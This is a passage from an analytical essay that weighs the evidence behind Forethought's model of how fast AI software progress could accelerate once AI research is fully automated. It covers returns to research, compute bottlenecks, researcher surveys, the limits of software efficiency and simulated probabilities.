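Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which avoids counting papers. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. Ho and Whitfill give compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, roughly their shares of OpenAI's research budget. With these weights, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which gives an r of about 0.96. This calculation leaves out academic research, where labour and compute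 probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

### Rising compute in the historical data

All these estimates come from years in which compute grew very quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which they cite, reports that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, brings large gains over older designs in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. A study that compares the best systems of different years would count the transformer's whole advantage as better software, even though researchers could obtain most of it only because they had more chips. With hardware fixed, r would be lower than estimates from such data.

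Forethought's reduction from 3 to 1.7 is meant to correct for this, but its size is based on image recognition and might be quite different for language models. Chan and colleagues also list reasons why r could be higher than the estimates. For example, the estimates leave out post-training improvements, and AI researchers might find approaches that need less compute.

Ho and Whitfill make a much larger correction for the loss of growing compute. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and stops growing, only the third that comes from labour can grow as AI improves. They therefore divide every estimate by three, which turns 1.2 to 1.9 into roughly 0.4 to 0.6 and the OpenAI figure into about 0.3, all well below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter at the corresponding step. These two corrections differ by more than the raw estimates do, and which is more appropriate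 depends on what kind of experiments drive progress. If only experiments near the largest scale matter, their number has barely grown, so the historical data already come from research with a nearly fixed supply of them and need little correction. If smaller experiments matter too, researchers have been able to run many more of them every year, and a large correction is appropriate.

### Can labour replace experiments?

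Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and examined how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first specification treats all research compute alike and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning labour can readily replace compute. The second measures compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. An elasticity below 1 would rule out a software-only explosion unless ideas became easier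 to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

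Davidson replies that software progress could still accelerate greatly if compute were a bottleneck. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which compute eventually limits progress, and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software improve about 30 times as fast. The median case in Forethought's model peaks below that limit, at about 11 times, although extra labour would help less as progress approached the limit. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments doesn't change the condition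 for an explosion, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at it. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck either if they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion, because each experiment still uses the same share of the available compute. Ho and Whitfill propose testing for a bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

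## Surveys and estimates of the first speed-up

Whether progress accelerates after ASARA arrives depends on r, but how long it takes also depends on the initial pace. In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speed-up halves the time needed for any given amount of progress. With the other inputs at their middle values, three years of AI progress would take about 29 months if software initially improved twice as fast as in 2020–2024, a little over seven months at eight times that pace, and less than two months at 32 times. Raising r from 0.8 to 3.6 has an effect of similar size.

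At the middle values, a speed-up of about 5 is enough to fit three years of progress into one, so it matters a lot whether the true figure is closer to 3 or 10. No company has ever had its research labour multiplied by 900, so Forethought relied on interviews, small polls, lists of possible gains and its own growth equation.

### Five interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had just gained an ASARA workforce. Each researcher first considered how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone, and was then asked how quickly the company would make 3, 10 or 30 years of progress at the normal rate, though some chose other periods.

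| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times over 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times over 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times over 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly much more | 20 times over 60 years' worth |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over 3 years' worth, about 3 times over 10 years' worth |
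| 5 | No estimate | 3 times over 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 times over 10 years' worth |

The geometric mean of the five answers for the shortest periods is 5, which matches the average Forethought uses. With so few answers, a single one can change the mean a lot. It would be 3.5 without the most optimistic researcher and 6.7 without the most cautious.

These answers refer to all AI progress, so Forethought doubles the 5 to get a speed-up of 10 for software alone. But the interviewers had said that compute would keep growing as before, and doubling would be right if it had stopped growing. If half of recent progress came from compute and that contribution continued unchanged, a total speed-up of T would require software to improve 2T − 1 times as fast. The lowest answer, 1.5, would then imply a software speed-up of 2 instead of 3. Converting each answer this way before averaging gives about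 8.4. Software's share of recent progress is also uncertain. If it was two-thirds, a total speed-up of 5 would mean a software speed-up of 7, and if it was one-third, 13.

The answers also combine the initial speed-up with later changes in pace. Researcher 4 expected progress to slow sharply after the first few years' worth, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to accelerate. In the model, r is meant to capture these changes, so an average over decades' worth of progress is a poor measure of the initial speed-up.

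The interviewers asked separately about gains from avoiding bugs, designing experiments better, running them at smaller scales, and allocating staff and chips better. Multiplying each researcher's answers together gives a geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software. I would give the 28 much less weight than the 10, because most of the separate answers concerned only the experimental part of a project, so multiplying them overstates the effect on the whole. The products also vary widely. Researcher 3's four answers multiply to between 400 and 20,000, while researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5, half that researcher's direct estimate.

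Most of the five thought that the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute. Another warned that some techniques work only in large models, so many small-scale experiments could miss them. They disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. One thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve on their choices. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that abundant labour might help find more of them.

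Forethought recruited all five through its authors' professional networks and says that they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies, so five academics might well have given a lower number. Those interviews focused on the path to automation, its risks and possible policies, so they don't provide a figure to replace the estimate of 5.

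### AI 2027's polls and lists

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from the question of how much less researchers would get done with less compute. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast on the same hardware has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of thought. If the shortage cut their output per hour of thought to a fifth, they would still get six times as much done in a day.

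In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would leave them working at 60% of their normal pace. This is the 40% slowdown that Forethought cites. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the remaining pace from 60% to 40% because they thought researchers at frontier companies depended more on compute. They lowered it again, to 22%, for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. They then multiplied this by 3, a factor they reached by brainstorming, to account for having 30 times as many researchers, which gave a speed-up of 21.

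Their adjustment halves the estimated speed-up, assuming every tenfold cut has the same proportional effect. The unadjusted median would give a speed-up of 14 times instead of 7 before counting the extra researchers, and 42 instead of 21 after. Individual answers to the poll ranged from 20% of the normal pace to no slowdown. On the same assumption, they imply speed-ups from about 3 to 30 times before counting the extra researchers.

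Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed ways abundant AI labour could help. They began with a "superhuman coder", which programs and runs experiments as well as the best human engineer but leaves people to choose most of the experiments. They guessed that a company could work 1.5 to 3 times as fast by concentrating its chips on the most urgent project, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended. Smaller experiments and less wasted compute would each multiply the speed by 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments would multiply it by 1.1 to 1.5. They combined these factors, made a small deduction because copies of one system share the same blind spots, and got 5.8, but settled on 5.

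Kokotajlo and Lifland then considered a "superhuman AI researcher", which would also match the best human at choosing experiments and interpreting the results, a skill known as research taste. Seven further factors raised the total to 417. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead. Multiplying many guesses makes such results likely, since seven factors that are each 30% too high make the total more than six times too high.

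Forethought's list of methods includes the 417 but leaves out the 25 that replaced it. The 25 is also less independent than it looks. It combines two estimates that both include a factor of 2.5, because these AI systems would all be as good as the best researcher. One estimate, 26, is built on the compute poll. The other, 24, doubles the average from Forethought's five interviews to get software progress, then applies the factor.

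*TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence about research taste. It expresses an AI system's taste as a compute multiplier, the factor by which good choices stretch a given amount of experimental compute. Among models since GPT-5.2, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch's index of general AI capability (95% interval: 3.1 to 8.8 points). But the test tasks run on a single chip and return quick, clear scores. Frontier experiments are much larger and run in parallel, so taste may not improve at the same rate there.

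The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model used for *AI 2027*, predicts fully automated coding about three to five years later than the old model did, partly because its estimated speed-ups before full automation are smaller. This is a reason to trust the estimate of 5 for a superhuman coder less, but it is little evidence about the jump at full automation.

### The growth equation's estimate of 15

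Forethought also estimated the speed-up from its growth equation, by treating the number of AI researchers and their thinking speed separately. With labour's share of research input (α) at 0.5 and the exponent for duplicated effort (λ) at 0.6, the calculation is:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Both together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

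Making researchers think faster helps more than adding researchers because it avoids the duplication and waiting of parallel work. One person thinking 30 times as fast can finish each step before starting the next, so the exponent for duplicated effort applies only to the number of researchers. Neither faster thinking nor more researchers makes an experiment run faster, so 30 times the speed gives a factor of 5.5 instead of 30.

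The 15-fold estimate applies the duplication penalty only to the number of researchers, while the equation behind the simulations applies it to all research input. Under that equation, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a 7.7-fold speed-up (900^0.3), however the increase is divided between speed and numbers. About half of the 15-fold estimate therefore comes from exempting speed from the penalty. The exemption makes sense for a single fast thinker, but less so for a team whose fast members spend much of their time waiting for one another's experiments.

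The estimated speed-up also depends on how much compute limits research. It falls from 15 to about 6 if labour is given one-third of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. It is about 7.5 if labour and compute have equal weight but the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, a case Davidson has considered.

### A company with fewer, slower researchers

Suppose a frontier AI company had 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Anyone who expects its progress to collapse has some reason to expect a large gain from having 30 times more researchers who each think 30 times faster. Forethought includes this thought experiment among its methods but doesn't attach a number to it. Chan and colleagues make the same argument with ten times fewer researchers, or researchers who are ten times slower, but say the size and duration of any speed-up are uncertain.

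Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimates the speed-up by comparing three imaginary companies. The ordinary company has 4,000 employees and a year to work. The slow company has the same total compute, but only a week to work and 800 employees, none better than the ordinary company's median. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that the ordinary company could match the slow one's achievements in at most a tenth of its year. The automated company has 200,000 workers, all of world-class ability, and the equivalent of 50 years. By symmetry, it should work at least ten times as fast as the ordinary company, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

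Forethought's equation gives similar figures, about 11 for the step from slow to ordinary and 23 for the step from ordinary to automated, before counting any difference in ability. This is weak confirmation, because the equation assumes the symmetry that the thought experiment is meant to support. In an equation of this form, if multiplying labour by 50 speeds up research by some factor, dividing labour by 50 slows it by the same factor.

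The symmetry could fail if companies already balance labour and compute well. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its water but gain little with a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, since the field has kept progressing while its compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in about twelve years. They also imagine aliens who have as much compute as humans but whose researchers are as slow as those in the slow company. To these aliens, human researchers would look like the automated company, so without further evidence there is little reason to think that returns to labour happen to run out at the human level.

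Today's methods also suit today's mix of people and chips. A company that suddenly lost most of its labour would struggle partly because its methods were designed for a larger staff, and there would be no corresponding gain when labour became abundant. A fairer comparison would be with a field that had always had few, slow researchers and had developed methods to suit them. It would be behind today's field, but it is very hard to guess how far.

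### Why Forethought chose 2 to 32

| Method | Estimated speed-up of software progress |
| --- | --- |
| Five interviews, asked about progress overall | 10 |
| The same interviews, asked about separate gains | 28 |
| Poll on a cut in compute, plus a guess about extra researchers | 21 |
| List of gains from a superhuman coder | 5 |
| List of gains from a superhuman AI researcher | 417, which its authors replaced with 25 |
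| Growth equation | 15 |
| Company with fewer, slower researchers | Large, but no figure from Forethought |

Forethought chose a range of 2 to 32 from these estimates, with a log-uniform distribution like the one for r. The median is 8, which is lower than every figure in the table except the 5. Forethought chose low values because weaker AI systems will probably have helped make some of the easiest improvements before ASARA arrives, leaving harder ones for ASARA.

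Forethought doesn't calculate the size of this discount, but its growth equation shows how far ahead software would have to be for a given discount. With β at 0.25, the pace halves for every four doublings that software is ahead of where human researchers alone would have taken it. Reducing 15 to 8 requires a lead of a little under four doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the recent rate. Reducing it to 2 would require a lead of almost three years. A lead of about a year seems plausible, since AI already contributes to research. Researchers at Anthropic have estimated that it makes them about four times as productive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* says this is probably too high.

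The speed-up is also measured against 2020–2024, so some of it should appear before full automation. If the total speed-up is 8 and earlier systems had already made software progress four times as fast, deploying ASARA would only double the pace. The time left after full automation would be no longer, but people would have had a chance to see progress speed up beforehand.

The bounds also cover some disagreement about what full automation means. Forethought mentions definitions that would increase research labour from tenfold to 100,000-fold. If all the extra labour counted as parallel copies, the smallest and largest increases would give speed-ups of 2 and 32, which match the bounds. Forethought does not derive its bounds this way, and the match may be a coincidence.

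A median of 8 still looks high beside some other forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. In scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the forecast rose to 18%. Tripling overall progress would take a software speed-up of about 5 if compute kept growing, and in Forethought's distribution the chance of exceeding 5 is about two-thirds. Much of the gap could come from the study's deadline and from its condition, which falls short of full automation, but the gap is wide enough that forecasters outside the field might not consider 8 cautious.

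## Estimates of how far software can improve before it hits limits

Better software can get only so much out of a fixed stock of chips. Forethought estimates that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude short of its effective limits when ASARA arrives, and treats every distance in that range as equally likely. In the model, this distance determines how quickly r falls as software improves.

The distance to the limits has little effect on how long three years of AI progress would take. With the other inputs at their middle values, it would take about nine months if the limits were 6 OOMs away and about seven months if they were 16 OOMs away. The distance matters far more for the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one. Forethought counts each OOM as a year of progress, so software couldn't make ten years of progress if its limits were less than 10 OOMs away.

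### From ASARA to human learning

Nobody knows how to calculate the limits of software directly, so Forethought uses the human brain as a reference point. It assumes the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a thirty-year-old expert has learned everything they know with roughly 10^24 operations. Forethought assumes ASARA takes 10^28 operations to train and that, once trained, each of its operations is as useful as one in an expert's brain. ASARA would therefore need 10,000 times as much computation as a person (4 orders of magnitude more) to learn the same job.

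The assumption about usefulness fits the definition of ASARA. A company that used 10^21 operations a second to run its AI researchers could run the equivalent of a million brains. That is close to the 900,000 researchers that a company starting with 1,000 would need for ASARA's 900-fold increase in labour.

Both numbers in the comparison are uncertain, so Forethought widens its estimate of the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs. Forethought's earlier research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), assumed a training run ten times larger, which made the gap 5 OOMs and put the limits about 12 OOMs away. If ASARA took only 10^26 operations to train, the gap would be 2 OOMs, because its developers would already have made some of the improvements that Forethought expects to come later.

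### Beyond human learning

Human learning is itself far from perfect. Forethought lists seven ways in which an AI system might learn more efficiently than a person:

| Weakness of human learning | Possible gain from removing it | Gain in OOMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Much of the data is irrelevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
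| The relevant data is of poor quality | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints on the brain | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Most people fall short of the best human brain possible | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Evolution did not find the best learning rules | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| People must coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven together | | 4 to 14 |

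Some of these ranges come with a rough calculation. The factor of 3 for irrelevant data comes from the fact that people spend at most eight hours a day on focused learning, while an AI system could learn for 24. For variation between people, Forethought estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is equivalent to about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then take a little over three doublings, or a factor of ten.

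Other ranges are closer to guesses. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours, whereas AI training can adjust a whole network at once. But chips are limited by how fast they can fetch data from memory, among other things, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together. Forethought says it's hard to know how these differences add up and suggests a range of 3 to 100 times. It gives 3 to 30 times for better learning rules, because evolution searches blindly and the human genome can hold only about a billion bits of instructions.

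Forethought cut the top of the range from 14 OOMs to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. For example, better learning rules might be possible only because AI is free of the brain's physical constraints. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between ASARA and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16.

The size of the cut is a judgement. The first version of the paper gave the sum of the high ends as 12. When Lukas Finnveden pointed out that they add up to 14, Davidson corrected the sum but left the top of the range at 10. A total of 14 is doubtful because it requires all seven gains to be as large as possible, but the low end is just as doubtful because it requires them all to be as small as possible. If the gains were independent and every value on a logarithmic scale were equally likely, their total would most likely be about 9 OOMs, with a 90% chance of falling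 between roughly 6.7 and 11.3. Forethought's range of 4 to 10 is centred on 7, which implies that the gains overlap quite a lot.

Greenblatt reaches a broadly similar conclusion in *Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production*. He guesses that AI could be 100 to 10 million times (2 to 7 OOMs) as efficient as the brain at tasks such as coding and engineering. His figures are for running AI systems, whereas Forethought's are for training them, so his estimate only loosely supports theirs.

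### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest item in the table depends on an argument about how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers in its network). This rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained to test it.

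The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play a role similar to parameters. It should learn from about 2 × 10^15 data points according to the Chinchilla rule. A person who takes in one data point a second for thirty years gets only 10^9, two million times too few. A much smaller network could do as well with somewhat more data and far less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on Epoch's estimates of r, calculated that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude.

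Taken literally, the calculation implies that a network could match human learning with about 3 × 10^19 operations. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was nowhere near matching a person. The brain must therefore follow a different scaling law from language models, or the same law with very different constants. The brain may still have too little data for its size, since no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. But the size of the saving is unknown, which is why Forethought's range for this item is so wide.

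AI developers have gained much less from Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching to it from an earlier rule made training about 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023's models. Developers had never strayed as far from the best ratio of parameters to training data as the brain apparently has, so this doesn't rule out a larger gain.

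The gain would also require a lot of data. Using 10^24 operations as the rule recommends would take nearly 2 × 10^12 pieces of data, as many as a person would encounter in almost 60,000 years. AI developers have that much text, but not that much data on how to do AI research well.

Optimists reply that humans prove much less data can be enough. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which discusses Davidson's views, gives the example of a teenager learning to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less data than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. But if the Chinchilla argument is right, people may need so little data partly because their brains use so much computation on each piece of it. An AI system could then save data by using more computation, or save computation by using more data, but it couldn't get the full benefit of both.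 Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion.

### More capability or lower cost

A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a more capable model with the same compute, or an equally capable model with less. The two uses are nearly interchangeable for small gains but not for large ones, because the compute needed for a given capability soon reaches a minimum. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4 needs to produce a single token. Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs is for getting more capability from a fixed amount of training compute, and Forethought thinks the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by much less.

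Forethought itself raises the objection that no measured gain in training efficiency has come close to its midpoint estimate of 11 OOMs. The largest gain it cites is a hundredfold fall, or 2 OOMs, in the compute needed to match GPT-2, over about three years. In image recognition, the compute needed to match a leading system from 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a larger total gain of about 20,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, over nine years.

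Finnveden replied that these records measure reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and that Forethought already expects less room for improvement there. Davidson agreed that this weakened the objection, and said he knew of no data on gains in new capabilities. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the source of the 44-fold figure, had also argued that new capabilities might represent a gain of 100 times or more.

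Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model released five years later that took about as much compute to train but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch estimates that matching this improvement through compute alone would have required multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOMs over the five years. This is only one pair of models and one test, but it suggests that capability gains from a fixed budget have been similar in size to the cost reductions.

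Finnveden also pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, so very large gains do happen. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas most of the software gains in question would have to surpass the brain. He suggested energy efficiency as a fairer comparison. The brain performs about 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, and Landauer's limit, a physical law, would allow about 3 × 10^19 on conventional computers. That leaves almost 6 OOMs above the brain, near the middle of Forethought's range of 4 to 10. The similarity may well be a coincidence, because we can infer little from the physics of heat about how efficiently a mind can learn.

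### Gains that depended on more compute

Past gains may also be a poor guide to progress while compute stays fixed. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small language models with older techniques to measure how much each improvement had contributed. At small scales, all the improvements they tested or found in other studies together gave less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, from 6-fold in their smallest comparisons to 26-fold with thirty times as much compute. They extrapolate that it was about 350-fold for the largest models of 2023.

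If that is right, 11 more OOMs on fixed hardware will be harder to reach than the historical record suggests. However, the extrapolation covers about five OOMs of compute, and the developers of ASARA would already have enormous amounts of compute. If they found a design that beat the transformer as much as the transformer beat the LSTM, they could get most of the benefit immediately. Epoch AI suspects that such designs are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but adds that better data might bring large gains without more compute.

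### From orders of magnitude to years

Forethought equates 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of AI progress because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Davidson and colleagues attribute this growth to compute increasing 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold.

If software has been improving faster than that, the same distance equals fewer years of progress. The guess in Epoch's article is that software has recently improved about tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Combined with the same growth in compute, this would mean effective compute has grown about 42-fold a year, or 1.6 OOMs. The limits would then be roughly 4 to 10 years of progress away, and making ten years of progress in one year would be almost impossible.

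A new AI paradigm could also make the conversion wrong in the opposite direction. Davidson gives the example of a paradigm in which doubling compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does now. AI could then make progress that would have taken decades at the old rate, while its algorithms became only slightly more efficient by the new paradigm's standards.

### Erdil and Barnett's single order of magnitude

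Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a software explosion to end after less than one order of magnitude of improvement. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that a large supply of ideas can't fully replace data from experiments, which would hold even if the limits of software were extremely far away. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, Erdil and Barnett say, the fixed supply of compute would soon stop the explosion.

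Forethought's own equations can produce a similar result. Lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.7 in the formula from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, with labour and compute still weighted equally, cuts the maximum speed-up from about 30 times to about 5. At the middle value of β, improvements get harder to find so quickly that the pace falls by a factor of four with each year of AI progress. Even with unlimited labour, software would then be back to its old pace of improvement after about 1.2 years of progress, or 1.2 OOMs. If r were 3.6, improvements would get harder to find much more slowly, and the return to the old pace would take about 3.5 OOMs.

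The weak point is the elasticity, which Erdil and Barnett take from manufacturing. They concede that their evidence is too poor to rule out a value of 1 or more for AI research. They also note that, of the software fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress. This fits their view but doesn't show how replaceable compute is. Greenblatt argues that better algorithms reduce the compute many experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them, though he expects a smaller reduction for experiments that train a model from scratch.

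Davidson and colleagues consider a wide range of outcomes plausible. In one of their scenarios, the software explosion slows after about 3 orders of magnitude, and further progress depends on more and better chips. In another, it continues for 6 or more.

### How wide the range should be

Other critics think Forethought's range is too narrow. One commenter asked why the gain from better learning rules should be 3 to 30 times, when known physics would also allow 300 or 3 million. The commenter also worried that readers would see a formal simulation and assume its inputs had solid evidence behind them. Davidson replied that this item was really a guess at "all other possible improvements" and was especially ungrounded. He had asked people with relevant expertise how large the gains might be, then had others review the numbers. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's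 range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

He disagreed that the estimate contains no information. The gap between ASARA and the brain could have turned out much larger or smaller, and readers can check the reasoning behind several of the other items. This argument seems fair for the lower part of the range. The evidence for an upper bound is much weaker because it is mainly people's sense that 14 OOMs is too many.

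Finnveden didn't find the high end so extreme, given that the question is what arbitrarily advanced technology could do. In response, Davidson reran the simulation with a maximum of 16 orders of magnitude above the brain instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%, and the chance of more than fifteen years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. Davidson thought 16 was reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

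How r changes as software approaches its limits may matter more than how far away those limits are. If returns collapsed early, even very distant limits would make no difference. In Forethought's median case, the limits are 11 OOMs away, but r falls steadily and progress almost stops long before software reaches them. After seven years' worth of progress, the next doubling of software would take more than a year. If r instead stayed at 1.2 until software was within about one OOM of its limits, and nothing else changed, ten years' worth of AI progress would take just over ten months.

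## What the simulations find and how much time they leave

Each of the model's inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so a single run is not very informative. Forethought therefore ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation) and counted how often three or ten years of AI progress happened in a year or less. The headline probabilities are the shares of runs in which this occurred. They reflect Forethought's uncertainty about the inputs, but not about whether the model itself is right.

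### Drawing the inputs

Each run needs four numbers.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) when ASARA arrives | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the effective limits, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

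The first three follow log-uniform distributions, and the distance to the limits follows a uniform one. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by 11% at the bottom of the range for p and by 52% at the top.

Forethought draws the four numbers independently, including r and p, even though r equals p divided by β. A high draw of p at a given r therefore implies a high β, meaning that ideas quickly get harder to find. Forethought anticipates the objection that it should draw p and β instead and calculate r from them. Its reply, which seems reasonable, is that the historical evidence bears directly on r, so anyone who raises their estimate of p should also raise β to stay consistent with that evidence.

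The assumption that p and the initial speed-up are independent is harder to defend. In the growth equation, 900 times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of 900^p, which is about 3 when p is 0.15 and about 59 when p is 0.6. A high p should therefore go with a large initial speed-up. Linking the two would probably produce more extreme runs in both directions, because a higher p makes progress speed up faster when r is above 1 and slow down faster when r is below 1. Forethought expects a more sophisticated procedure to make little difference compared with the uncertainty about the inputs.

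### The probabilities

For comparison, the last column below keeps Forethought's distributions for the speed-up and the limits but sets r to exactly 1 in every run, so the pace of software progress jumps once and then stays constant until software reaches its limit.

| Amount of AI progress | Within | Forethought's simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
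| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

At a constant pace, three years of AI progress take 72 months divided by the initial speed-up, so they fit into a year if the speed-up is at least 6. About 60% of the draws are that high. The feedback loop gets most of the attention in this debate, but including it barely changes the best-known result, the probability of fitting three years of progress into one. In some runs, the loop accelerates progress enough to meet that mark despite an initial speed-up below 6. In a similar number, progress slows and misses the mark despite an initial speed-up above 6.

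The feedback loop matters much more for the faster outcomes. It doubles the chance of three years of progress in four months, and it accounts for the entire chance of ten years in four months. The runs are also quite polarised. In 43% of them, three years of progress never fit into one year, and in more than 70% of the rest, they fit into four months.

These probabilities refer to the fastest stretch of each run. In a run with an initial speed-up of 2, an r that starts at 2.4 and the other inputs at their medians, the first three years of progress take almost 13 months from deployment. The run still counts towards the 57% because a slightly later stretch contains three years of progress in 11.5 months. The chance that three years of progress arrive within a year *of deployment* must therefore be somewhat below 57%.

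Software can make ten years of progress in one year only if its limits are more than ten years of progress away, which is true in 60% of the draws, and r stays high for long enough. Lukas Finnveden separated these two conditions with further experiments on the model. Removing the limit raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to about 60%. With a limit but a constant r until software reached it, the chance was 33%, close to the product of the two separate probabilities. The remaining fall to 18% comes from the assumption that r declines steadily as software approaches its limits. Finnveden found that this decline reduces the chance of three years of progress in one year by only 5–10%.

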